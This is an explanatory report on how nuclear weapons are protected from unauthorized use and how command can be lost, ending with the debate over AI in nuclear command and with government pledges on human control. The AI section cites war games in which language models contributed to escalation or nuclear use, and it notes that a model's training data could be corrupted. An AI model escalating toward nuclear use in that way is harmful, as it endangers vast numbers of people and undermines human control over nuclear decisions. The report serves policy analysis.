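Part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on the night of 15 July 2016. Independent researchers estimated that the United States had about 50 B61 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base that US forces also use. The US government neither confirms nor denies the presence of nuclear weapons at particular sites. The bombs were thought to be in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters, with American guards.

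Tanker aircraft from Incirlik had refuelled fighters flown by the coup plotters. The Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, temporarily closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside electricity for about a week, leaving the Americans to rely on generators. There is no public evidence that either side approached the vaults, and US officials said their forces had kept control.

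None of the four kinds of control over the bombs failed, so Incirlik was at most a near miss. But American custody at the base depended on a host whose own chain of command had broken down. Guards can hold off a small group of intruders, but they would have had much more trouble if a Turkish unit had besieged the base or a long civil war had cut off supplies and reinforcements.

Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said no one could know whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs in a prolonged civil conflict, and some specialists wanted to remove them from Turkey. Others replied that a captor could not have detonated the bombs without the codes for their locks. The locks reduce the risk of an immediate nuclear explosion, but the American documents would count even locked bombs as out of control from the moment they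 were seized. The captor would also have had the nuclear material inside them and time to work on the locks.

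## How are nuclear weapons made useless to anyone who seizes them?

After the coup attempt at Incirlik, people who thought the American bombs there were safe pointed to the bombs' coded locks. Such locks are part of use control, the devices and procedures that keep anyone without valid authority from detonating a nuclear weapon. Use control must also keep the weapon ready for people who do have authority, and much of its history is a dispute over which aim should take priority.

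### Always and never

An American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons.

Almost anything that makes a weapon harder to misuse adds a way for an authorized attack to fail. A lock can jam, or an enemy can destroy the headquarters that holds the code. Storing warheads away from their missiles makes a theft less useful, but it also delays a launch. A crew that can fire a weapon within minutes and without outside help can also fire it without authorization if it mutinies.

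*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of the nine nuclear-armed states, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with the term "always/never dilemma". It finds that each state balances the two demands slightly differently and that the balance changes over time. In the United States early in the nuclear age, President Dwight Eisenhower and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and later the land-based missiles, leaned towards "always", while the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and later President John F. Kennedy leaned towards "never".

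Feaver also distinguished assertive control, in which political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, from delegative control, in which they pass it to military commanders. Under assertive control, a rebellious colonel cannot fire the weapons, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may leave the whole country unable to fire them. Delegative control is more likely to survive such an attack, but it depends on the discipline of every commander who has a weapon.

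*Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. The steps that guarantee readiness also remove barriers to unwanted use. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because no crisis between nuclear states has ended in nuclear use.

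The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the choice between two labels has held back the study of smaller nuclear powers. In the Institute for Security and Technology podcast *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, he argues that every state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, whether or not it also hands over the authority to use them, so the useful question is when. A coded lock, for example, gives leaders tight control until they release the code and almost none afterwards.

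### American bombs on allied aircraft

The modern coded lock came out of a worry about American weapons based with allies. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with the forces of several NATO countries so that those forces could respond quickly to a Soviet invasion. The weapons were supposed to stay in American custody until the president released them. Late that year, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, later described fighter aircraft with foreign markings carrying American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry with a rifle.

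Officials from the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department visited ten sites in April 1962 and found that little had changed. According to *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a declassified account of the trip, the American custodians at the Air Force sites carried pistols only to protect themselves, while the host country's forces controlled access and dealt with intruders. Allied troops also helped enforce the rule that no American should be alone with a weapon.

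The account concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves to the mated weapons", meaning those already attached to aircraft or missiles. American custody of the warheads on Jupiter missiles was "essentially symbolic". This was awkward for the State Department, which had defended the arrangements as lawful partly by arguing that Americans controlled access. The Joint Committee also wondered whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of archivists' notes on the declassified papers.

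Nobody had stolen a weapon, but the allied guards who protected the weapons from outsiders were also best placed to take them, so adding more allied guards would not have helped. The United States could either station many more of its own troops at every site or change the weapons so that possession was not enough to use them.

### Kennedy's order of 1962

Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US records. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buy "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

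Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out what such devices might achieve. He listed four aims, in order of technical difficulty:

- to stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- to make a weapon unusable to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

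Existing safeguards gave some protection against a lone individual. Wiesner did not think engineers could yet make a seized weapon fully unusable, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He recommended research on such a weapon and wanted to install the available locks at once.

Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest covered only Jupiter warheads and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

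The memorandum didn't specify who would hold the codes. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold them, including the American custodian beside the weapon. If the custodian had the code, the weapon would be as ready for use as before, but someone who overpowered the custodian might also get the code. If a distant headquarters had it, the weapon would be safer from seizure but useless if the message with the code never arrived. The same lock could therefore support either assertive or delegative control.

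American commanders strongly opposed the locks at first because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that the devices would make weapons less reliable, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, reconstructed the history from public records. In his account, the generals accepted the locks because they could move locked weapons closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Better protection against unauthorized use therefore made the weapons more useful in war.

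The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave the highest national priority to work on the locks, which are still called permissive action links, or PALs. Installation was nevertheless slow. The locks were too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun. Bellovin found that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and that half of all PALs in 1981 were mechanical combination locks.

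### How the layers fit together

A thief has to get past several other layers of protection to reach a PAL. The outermost layer is physical security. Fences, sensors and patrols should detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, and barriers should slow the intruder until armed guards can respond. The Department of Defense also screens people who work with the weapons by checking their medical history, background and job records, interviewing them, and reassessing them periodically.

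Even people who pass this screening are not allowed to work alone. The two-person rule requires at least two approved people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Lewis and Tertrais note that the name "two-man rule" covers several arrangements. Two people may each have to turn a key or enter part of a code, or one official may have to verify another's order. A country can also run separate chains of command for warheads and launchers. All of these divide the ability to use a weapon among more people, which makes it harder for anyone to act without an order, but they fail if the people involved conspire.

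A coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), protects the weapon even if all the guards and custodians have failed or changed sides. The Department of Defense defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. This "enabling" code differs from an "authenticating" code, which proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. A captor with only the authenticating code might fool a crew but could not open the lock.

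Some codes protect the launcher instead. Crews of American land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers need an outside code, sent with the launch order, to use their weapons. A lock on a missile does not protect a warhead that someone has removed from it. The PALs on warheads for silo- and submarine-based missiles are unlocked before technicians fit the warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Once these warheads are on their missiles, the main coded barrier is therefore the one on the launch system.

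Many locks also limit the number of attempts. Bellovin reports that recent PAL codes have six or twelve digits and that the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. Two other devices can disable a weapon even if nobody has tried a code. Custodians can use a command disablement system to break essential parts without an explosion, if they have time before losing the weapon. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical parts and damages them automatically. The Department of Defense does not install either device on every weapon.

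Other parts of the weapon are designed to prevent accidental detonation. Barriers keep electrical energy away from the parts that cause a detonation, and switches called stronglinks let it through only when they receive a particular pattern of pulses. One pattern must come from a person, as a sign of human intent. Another usually comes from sensors that detect the expected flight of the bomb or missile. A lightning strike or a crash is extremely unlikely to produce either pattern. Other components, called weaklinks, fail early in a fire or a crash and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

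These are mainly safety features. The Department of Defense can set numerical limits for them because accidents are not deliberate. Before a weapon receives the signals to enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. No public figure exists for theft, and one would be hard to calculate because a thief can study the safeguards and look for the weakest.

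### What a six-digit code is worth

A simple calculation shows what a limit on attempts adds. Suppose that a lock has a six-digit code, chosen at random, and disables the weapon after five wrong tries. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000,000, possible codes. A thief who guesses five different ones has a chance of

5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000005,

or 1 in 200,000. With a twelve-digit code and the same limit, the chance falls to 1 in 200 billion.

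The limit leaves a thief very little chance of guessing the six-digit code. Without it, a thief making one guess every ten seconds could try all million codes in about 116 days, and on average would find the right one in about half that time.

The figures are illustrative, since the real limits on attempts are secret. A low limit also works against the "always" requirement, because an authorized crew can mistype a code. If the crew mistypes one entry in a hundred, and the errors are independent, it will get five in a row wrong only once in ten billion times. But errors are not always independent. If headquarters sends the wrong code, a careful crew will enter it as received five times and disable its own weapon.

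The sum also applies only to a thief who knows nothing about the code. An insider who knows it needs only one try, and so does anyone who gets it from the insider by bribery, threats or deception. A predictable code would also be easier to guess. The sum doesn't cover attempts to bypass the lock, whose success depends on the lock's engineering. A thief with ten weapons would have fifty guesses, but the chance of success would still be only about 1 in 20,000.

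### Were the Minuteman launch codes all zeros?

A lock gives no protection against a crew whose members all know the code, however long the code is. According to Bruce Blair, this was the case for years at the launch centres for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a prominent critic of nuclear command arrangements.

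Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that SAC had installed the locks but set them all to zero. The launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. Blair thought SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about locks interfering with a wartime order. Robert McNamara, who believed he had secured the missiles as defence secretary in the 1960s, said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him. Blair wrote that real codes replaced the zeros in 1977.

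The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. The Pentagon flatly denied that "a code consisting of eight zeros" had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). In a part of the reply quoted by the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force also explained that a crew must first enable a missile and that two separate control centres must then command the launch, using codes that the centres do not store.

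Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the switches on the panel that unlocked the missiles were to be set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned one more switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. A step to "insert unlock code" first appeared in the March 1978 edition.

According to SAC's declassified history for 1977, which Blair also quoted, SAC wanted to let one member of a two-person crew sleep on duty, so it needed another safeguard against an unauthorized launch. It therefore planned to remove the unlocking code from the launch centre and send it with the launch order. This explanation differs from Bellovin's 2004 guess that officials were reacting to an article on terrorism that Blair co-wrote in 1977.

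The evidence strongly supports Blair's main point, since SAC could hardly have removed the code from the launch centre in 1977 if it had not been there. It is less certain that the code was eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available, so the zeros might have been only a dial setting while the equipment supplied the real code. That would make the Air Force's denial technically true, but the crew would still have needed nothing from outside to unlock the missiles. The Air Force's description of codes stored elsewhere fits the arrangement after 1977, but Blair's claim is about the years before that.

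The claim is also narrower than the popular version, in which anyone who dialled eight zeros could start a nuclear war. Crews still had to turn their keys to launch. An all-zero code removed one barrier, the one meant to stop crews acting without orders or attackers who had taken over their launch centres.

Bellovin (2004) raised a different objection in *The secret code is 00000000*. He thought Blair had confused PALs, which sit inside a weapon, with controls on the launch vehicle. He also argued that PALs were a response to the physical capture of weapons and "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". The technical distinction is sound, but the historical evidence for his second claim is mixed. Wiesner's aims included stopping unauthorized use by American forces, although his memo was about weapons in Europe. In August 1963 the Pentagon had still not decided whether to put such devices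 on Minuteman, according to an archive's description of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

The Air Force now changes the Minuteman launch codes every year. Crews have to visit the launch sites to do it, and the process can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Countries that rely more on people

Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to have enabling codes. They do not list Britain, whose only nuclear weapons are on submarines. The crews can launch without a code from shore, but several officers have to cooperate, and they must first authenticate an order from the prime minister. The Royal Navy resisted locks in the 1960s, partly because it thought them an insult to senior officers. The BBC reported in 2007 that crews had armed the Royal Air Force's last nuclear bombs, which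 it retired in 1998, with a key much like one for a bicycle lock.

Britain's decision not to require codes is easier to defend for submarines than for bombs. A thief cannot easily board a submerged submarine, and a surprise attack on London might kill the only people able to send a code. But preventing unauthorized use then depends on the crew's discipline and the boat's isolation, which would offer little protection if the officers agreed to act without orders.

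The United States faced the same problem with its submarines but eventually chose a different solution. Bellovin found that the navy had added a use control system to its submarine-based missiles by 1997, and crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch. Britain and the United States both use the Trident missile, so the difference comes from how each government weighs the risk that a message won't reach the submarine against the risk that a crew will launch without authorization.

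The Soviet Union also preferred to rely on people. The United States offered it PAL technology in 1971, but the Soviets declined. Bellovin describes a system in which the armed forces, the KGB security service and a political officer watched one another. Moscow later added coded locks. A system of watchers needs no special technology, but it depends on the watchers being loyal to the same government, and that loyalty was in doubt when the Soviet Union broke up.

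India long kept warheads and missiles physically apart, under different organizations, so that a thief or a rebellious unit would need to get both. Keeping them apart is difficult on submarines, because their missiles must carry warheads at sea. Lewis and Tertrais point out that India commissioned its first home-built missile submarine in 2016 and that several other countries are moving nuclear weapons to sea, so more governments will have to choose between locking the weapons and trusting the crew.

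Pakistan says it uses both separation and codes. Its officials have said that they store the weapons unassembled in peacetime, that any step towards using them requires more than one person, and that Pakistani engineers developed the coded locks. Lewis and Tertrais accept that the locks exist, but outsiders have not been able to inspect them, so there is no public evidence of how well they work or how many weapons have them.

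*The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, but had decided not to share PALs. There were legal obstacles, and Pakistan feared that American technology might contain a secret switch to disable its weapons. A lock from a foreign supplier could therefore create a new way to lose control. In *Open-source PAL* (Bellovin, 2007), an online exchange, one participant suggested publishing a design that anyone could check, but Bellovin doubted that this would be fruitful.

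Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile, first tested in 2011, has added to the concern. Pakistan built it to stop an Indian armoured advance, so commanders might need to move assembled weapons near the front early in a war. Assembling them long before any order to fire would remove much of the protection against theft that separate storage provides. Arceneaux considers this kind of early handover dangerous. If the locks work and leaders hold back the codes, the danger is much smaller, but the missiles are also less likely to be ready when a commander wants them.

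### Valid orders and skilled thieves

A coded lock keeps a weapon from anyone without the code, but it is no safeguard against an unwise, unlawful or insane order from someone who has it. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, argued that the American system exists to "speedily enable, not block" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The military command centre puts the unlocking codes into the launch order and sends it directly to the crews, so the locks can stop a rogue crew but not a reckless president.

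The two-person rule does not close this gap, because it governs only the people who carry out the decision. Lewis and Tertrais describe the president's authority as sole, and William Perry, a former defence secretary, told an interviewer that a defence secretary has no authority to stop an order. The always/never dilemma applies to the president as it does to the crew. Requiring a second official's consent would add a check, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by killing or isolating either person.

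A lock mostly delays a skilled thief. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, but mentions only delay for PALs. The 1962 survey of NATO bases also concluded that a combination lock on the Jupiter launch controls would only slow a determined intruder. Bellovin found that people could bypass early PALs with difficulty, but that the newest type appears to resist this. His evidence is public and incomplete, so it cannot establish how long a modern weapon would resist a government laboratory's attempts to bypass its controls.

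A thief who could never detonate the weapon might still spread or sell the nuclear material inside it, or use that material to try to build a cruder bomb. The agency that designs the locks also works on ways to find and recover stolen weapons. The delay the locks create helps only if searchers reach the weapon in time.

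## How can command of nuclear forces be lost while the weapons stay in friendly hands?

A government can have all its nuclear warheads under guard and still lose command of them. Its leaders may not learn of an attack, may be unable to tell anyone what they have decided, or may send an order that never reaches the crews. The crews might also obey someone with no right to command them. Coded locks do little to prevent these failures and can make some of them worse.

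Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system that connects leaders to their nuclear forces. In the United States, the president exercises authority over nuclear operations through it. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that many ordinary military networks feed into them.

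### From warning to order

A surprise missile attack leaves the least time to respond. A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive in less than half that time.

The first step is warning. American satellites detect the heat of missile engines soon after launch, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles later. Officers compare the readings and judge whether the attack is real. They can miss an attack or believe in one that isn't happening. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a live US warning computer, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

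The Soviet Union had a similar scare in September 1983, when its Oko satellites signalled an attack by five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cite the case as an example of what can happen when armed forces rely on an immature, partly automated system.

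The next step is the president's decision. A military command centre connects the president to advisers, and the president chooses from prepared options and gives a code as proof of identity. This step fails if the president is dead or out of contact. It can also fail if the president is deceived, and Shanahan warns that an adversary could attempt this with fake audio or video of leaders.

The command centre then turns the decision into a short coded message and sends it by several routes, including cables, satellites and the low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the codes before they launch. If every route is broken, a valid order never reaches them. If a forged order passes the check, the crews will carry it out in good faith, much as a hijacked drone follows its captor's commands.

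According to Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*), launch orders in all known systems pass down a human chain of command, which is supposed to deliver valid orders and stop any others. No leader is known to have a button that fires missiles directly.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials cut the telephones at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house at Foros, in Crimea. They wanted him to declare a state of emergency or hand over power, and he refused. The cut also disabled his Cheget, a briefcase that connected him to the General Staff. It let him receive warning of an attack and give permission for a response, but it had no launch button. The officers who looked after the Cheget took it back to Moscow the next day, and Gorbachev remained cut off until 21 August.

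The other two briefcases belonged to the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was among the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, who reported to Yazov. Accounts differ on whether the two men could have authorized a launch without Gorbachev's briefcase.

The commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy reportedly agreed among themselves not to carry out nuclear orders from the plotters. This account depends heavily on the commanders' later recollections, and after the coup collapsed they had a strong reason to say they had resisted it. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to order a launch.

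Throughout the three days, the weapons stayed with their assigned units. Gorbachev remained the lawful president but had no way to exercise authority over the weapons. In Algeria in 1961, French officers knew that two rival authorities wanted their bomb and could choose between them. A Soviet missile crew might have had no such choice, because an order from the General Staff with the right codes would have looked the same whether or not the president had approved it.

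### Fifty missiles out of contact

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. The break lasted between 45 minutes and an hour, depending on the account.

Five underground launch centres shared responsibility for the 50 missiles. Each had ten of its own but could monitor the rest, and the centres took turns querying the missiles over a shared network. That night one centre began transmitting out of turn, and its signals interfered with the others. The crews shut down centres one after another until they had isolated the fault, and the Air Force sent people to the silos to check that the missiles were safe.

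Investigators traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card in a launch-centre computer. Heat and vibration had worked the card loose. The investigators found no sign of an attack.

The Air Force said that the president could still have launched the missiles, because specially equipped aircraft can send launch commands by radio if the underground centres fail. This reasonably answers the fear that the missiles had become useless, although the backup is slower because the aircraft must take off first. It does not address the risk of an unauthorized launch. Launch crews also watch for unauthorized launch commands and can normally block them, but they could not do this for missiles they could not monitor. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who exposed the all-zero launch codes, thought this was the more serious worry.

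Nobody else gained anything from the breakdown. It was more like a drone losing its link than a theft, except that each Minuteman was in a silo and would have done nothing without a command.

### Remedies and their price

A state that fears decapitation (an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off) can prepare substitutes. The United States kept a command post in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990, with a general on board. But a surviving general can help only if authorized to act.

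President Dwight Eisenhower gave such authority in advance, a practice known as pre-delegation. Instructions he approved in the late 1950s allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if the country came under attack and they had no time or means to reach the president. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968, partly by ruling out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The government has declassified many of the documents but has not disclosed whether any similar authority exists today.

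The risk of pre-delegation is that a commander might wrongly conclude that the president is dead. For at least the first few minutes, a distant headquarters may be unable to tell a broken cable from a destroyed capital.

In Britain, each prime minister instead leaves a sealed letter of instructions on every missile submarine, for the commander to open if there is good evidence that an attack has destroyed the British state. The prime minister makes the decision, but may do so years before the war and without knowing anything about it. The submarine's officers still have to judge whether the condition for opening the letter has been met.

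The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the "dead hand". In the usual account, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for two signs of an attack, loss of contact with the General Staff and sensor readings that indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If both appeared, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below.

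Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, said that people made the final decision. Popular accounts leave out the crew and describe a machine that would retaliate by itself. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) write more cautiously in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* that Perimeter "reportedly allows for some automated operations" and that questions remain about how it works. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

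Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the Soviet Union safer, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This serious argument also applies to the British letters. Its weakness is that leaders have to loosen their control during a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. A few officers underground would then decide whether to launch, based on sensor readings and lost contact with the leadership. Requiring three separate signs makes a mistake less likely, but an accidental explosion and a communications failure could still occur together.

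### What is known about cyber threats

Most public knowledge of cyber threats to NC3 concerns weaknesses that governments found in their own systems. According to Blair, the Pentagon discovered in the 1990s that outsiders might have been able to break into the radio network that carries launch orders to submarines and insert one of their own. The Navy then gave crews new procedures for checking that an order was valid.

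Blair also wrote in 2017 that reviews after the F.E. Warren incident had found a way for hackers to shut down the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles, and that repairs could have taken days or weeks. This weakness would have stopped an authorized launch, whereas the first could have led to an unauthorized one. The government has not published the reviews, so both claims rest largely on Blair, who was well informed but a committed critic of American nuclear policy.

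There is no public evidence that an enemy has broken into any country's launch system. In 2020, intruders reached the business networks of the US agency that builds nuclear warheads, but those networks do not carry launch orders.

Old equipment has given some protection against cyberattack. Until 2019 one American system for sending nuclear orders stored data on eight-inch floppy disks and had no connection to the internet. But old parts wear out, and few people know how to repair them. Modern replacements are more reliable and easier to maintain, but contain far more software for an attacker to study. Congress has required yearly assessments of how well the nuclear command system would withstand a cyberattack, and the detailed results are secret.

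An intrusion could also be dangerous if the victim misreads its purpose. Some satellites support both conventional and nuclear forces. Lin describes a future war in which one side lets an AI system with no role in nuclear command attack satellites that help aim conventional weapons, and the other side takes this as a strike on its nuclear forces.

### Should AI have a role?

Computers have supported nuclear operations since the late 1950s, when the American air defence network SAGE began combining radar tracks of incoming bombers and directing fighters towards them. McDonnell and colleagues call it an early use of artificial intelligence by the standards of its day. The current debate is about the many jobs that come before and after a decision on nuclear war, since almost nobody in it wants a machine to make the decision itself.

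The best case for AI is that it could save time. McDonnell and colleagues, writing for the American research organization CNA at the State Department's request, found that it might provide earlier warning and speed up the delivery of orders, leaving leaders more time to think. They also saw possible benefits for the safety of weapons and the survival of nuclear forces, but they listed shorter decision times among the risks. Either effect on decision time is possible. If software takes two minutes off the analysis of radar data, a president could use the time to ask another question, or the staff could come to expect a decision two minutes sooner.

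The CNA researchers finished most of their work by February 2022, before chatbots built on large language models became widely used. The SIPRI report of October 2025 is more concerned with those models. Very few nuclear crises have occurred, so engineers have little real data to train a specialized system. Su and colleagues think this shortage pushes engineers towards language models trained on general text. They cite war games in which such models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. Those games used older models, and newer ones may behave differently. The shortage of real cases is a harder problem, because it also prevents anyone from testing a model properly.

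Rarity makes every warning system hard to trust, whether or not it contains AI. Suppose that a system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over those thousand years it would raise 100 false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be

1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and the chance of a real attack would be much higher during a severe crisis. But they show why officers need evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm.

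Lin uses the 1979 training tape to make this point. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains exactly the data that an attack would produce. This argument is persuasive if the AI has only the data in the central computer. But the officers in 1979 found the mistake by asking the stations directly, and an AI system with its own connection to the stations could have made the same check. The example is therefore stronger evidence for using independent sources than for relying on people rather than machines.

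People may also fail to use their own judgment, even when they are free to overrule a computer. Shanahan, Lin and the SIPRI paper all warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003 had about a minute to question what its screen showed, and a president might have only a few minutes. The SIPRI paper adds that someone could corrupt the data used to train a model, and that the resulting errors would be hard to notice because the model is opaque.

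Lin suggests judging each use of AI separately. AI is less risky where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, there is a clear right answer to check it against, and the rest of the system can work without it. Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out meets all four conditions. Attack warning falls short on the first two, and the right answer may not be clear until the warheads land or fail to arrive. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for example by helping to screen the people who work with nuclear weapons.

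A minority has gone further. In a 2019 exchange recounted by McDonnell and colleagues, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own AI-based "dead hand" because faster weapons were leaving too little time to respond. Luke O'Brien called this a "recipe for disaster", partly because an enemy might destroy the sensors early in a war and leave the system to decide from whatever data remained. Jaganath Sankaran proposed nearly the opposite, a system that would advise against a launch when frightened leaders were convinced that an attack was coming. Errors by Sankaran's system would be safer, though a country could still lose its forces if the system wrongly dismissed a real attack.

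How far governments have brought AI into nuclear command is unclear. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quoted General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who had told senators that March that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The two statements are compatible only if a system that helps people decide does not count as part of the decision procedure. Shanahan worries more that leaders may not know when AI has shaped the intelligence they receive, and he wants analysts to tell them.

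### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026). It lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea.

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" matters most, because it appears to include the analysis of warning data. However, the working paper is a statement of policy, which any of the three could change. France cited the pledge again in its report to the treaty's 2026 conference.

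An attempt to spread the wording had mixed results. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), another SIPRI paper, reports that the United States included it in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023. The United States had dropped it by November, after consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in the 2024 REAIM blueprint, and Pakistan endorsed that blueprint along with the original three.

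US law is narrower, covering how a decision is carried out but not the information behind it. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The provision has more legal weight than a diplomatic paper, but it sets no test that an AI system must pass. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The new text omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", so an official could perhaps satisfy it with one person somewhere in the process.

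Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it is not binding and covers only the decision to use the weapons. A Chinese white paper in November 2025 called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. The Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

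The UN General Assembly asked for more in a resolution on AI in NC3, which it adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the resolution on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the nine opponents. The other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

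In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies under which those systems would never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although it cited their earlier pledges with approval and they had largely accepted its principle. They may have objected to being told to publish and explain how they apply that principle. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda again for its 2026 session.

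In the most recent appeal, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 95.5 WSB, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
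|---|---|---|
| British, French and US working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Political pledge |
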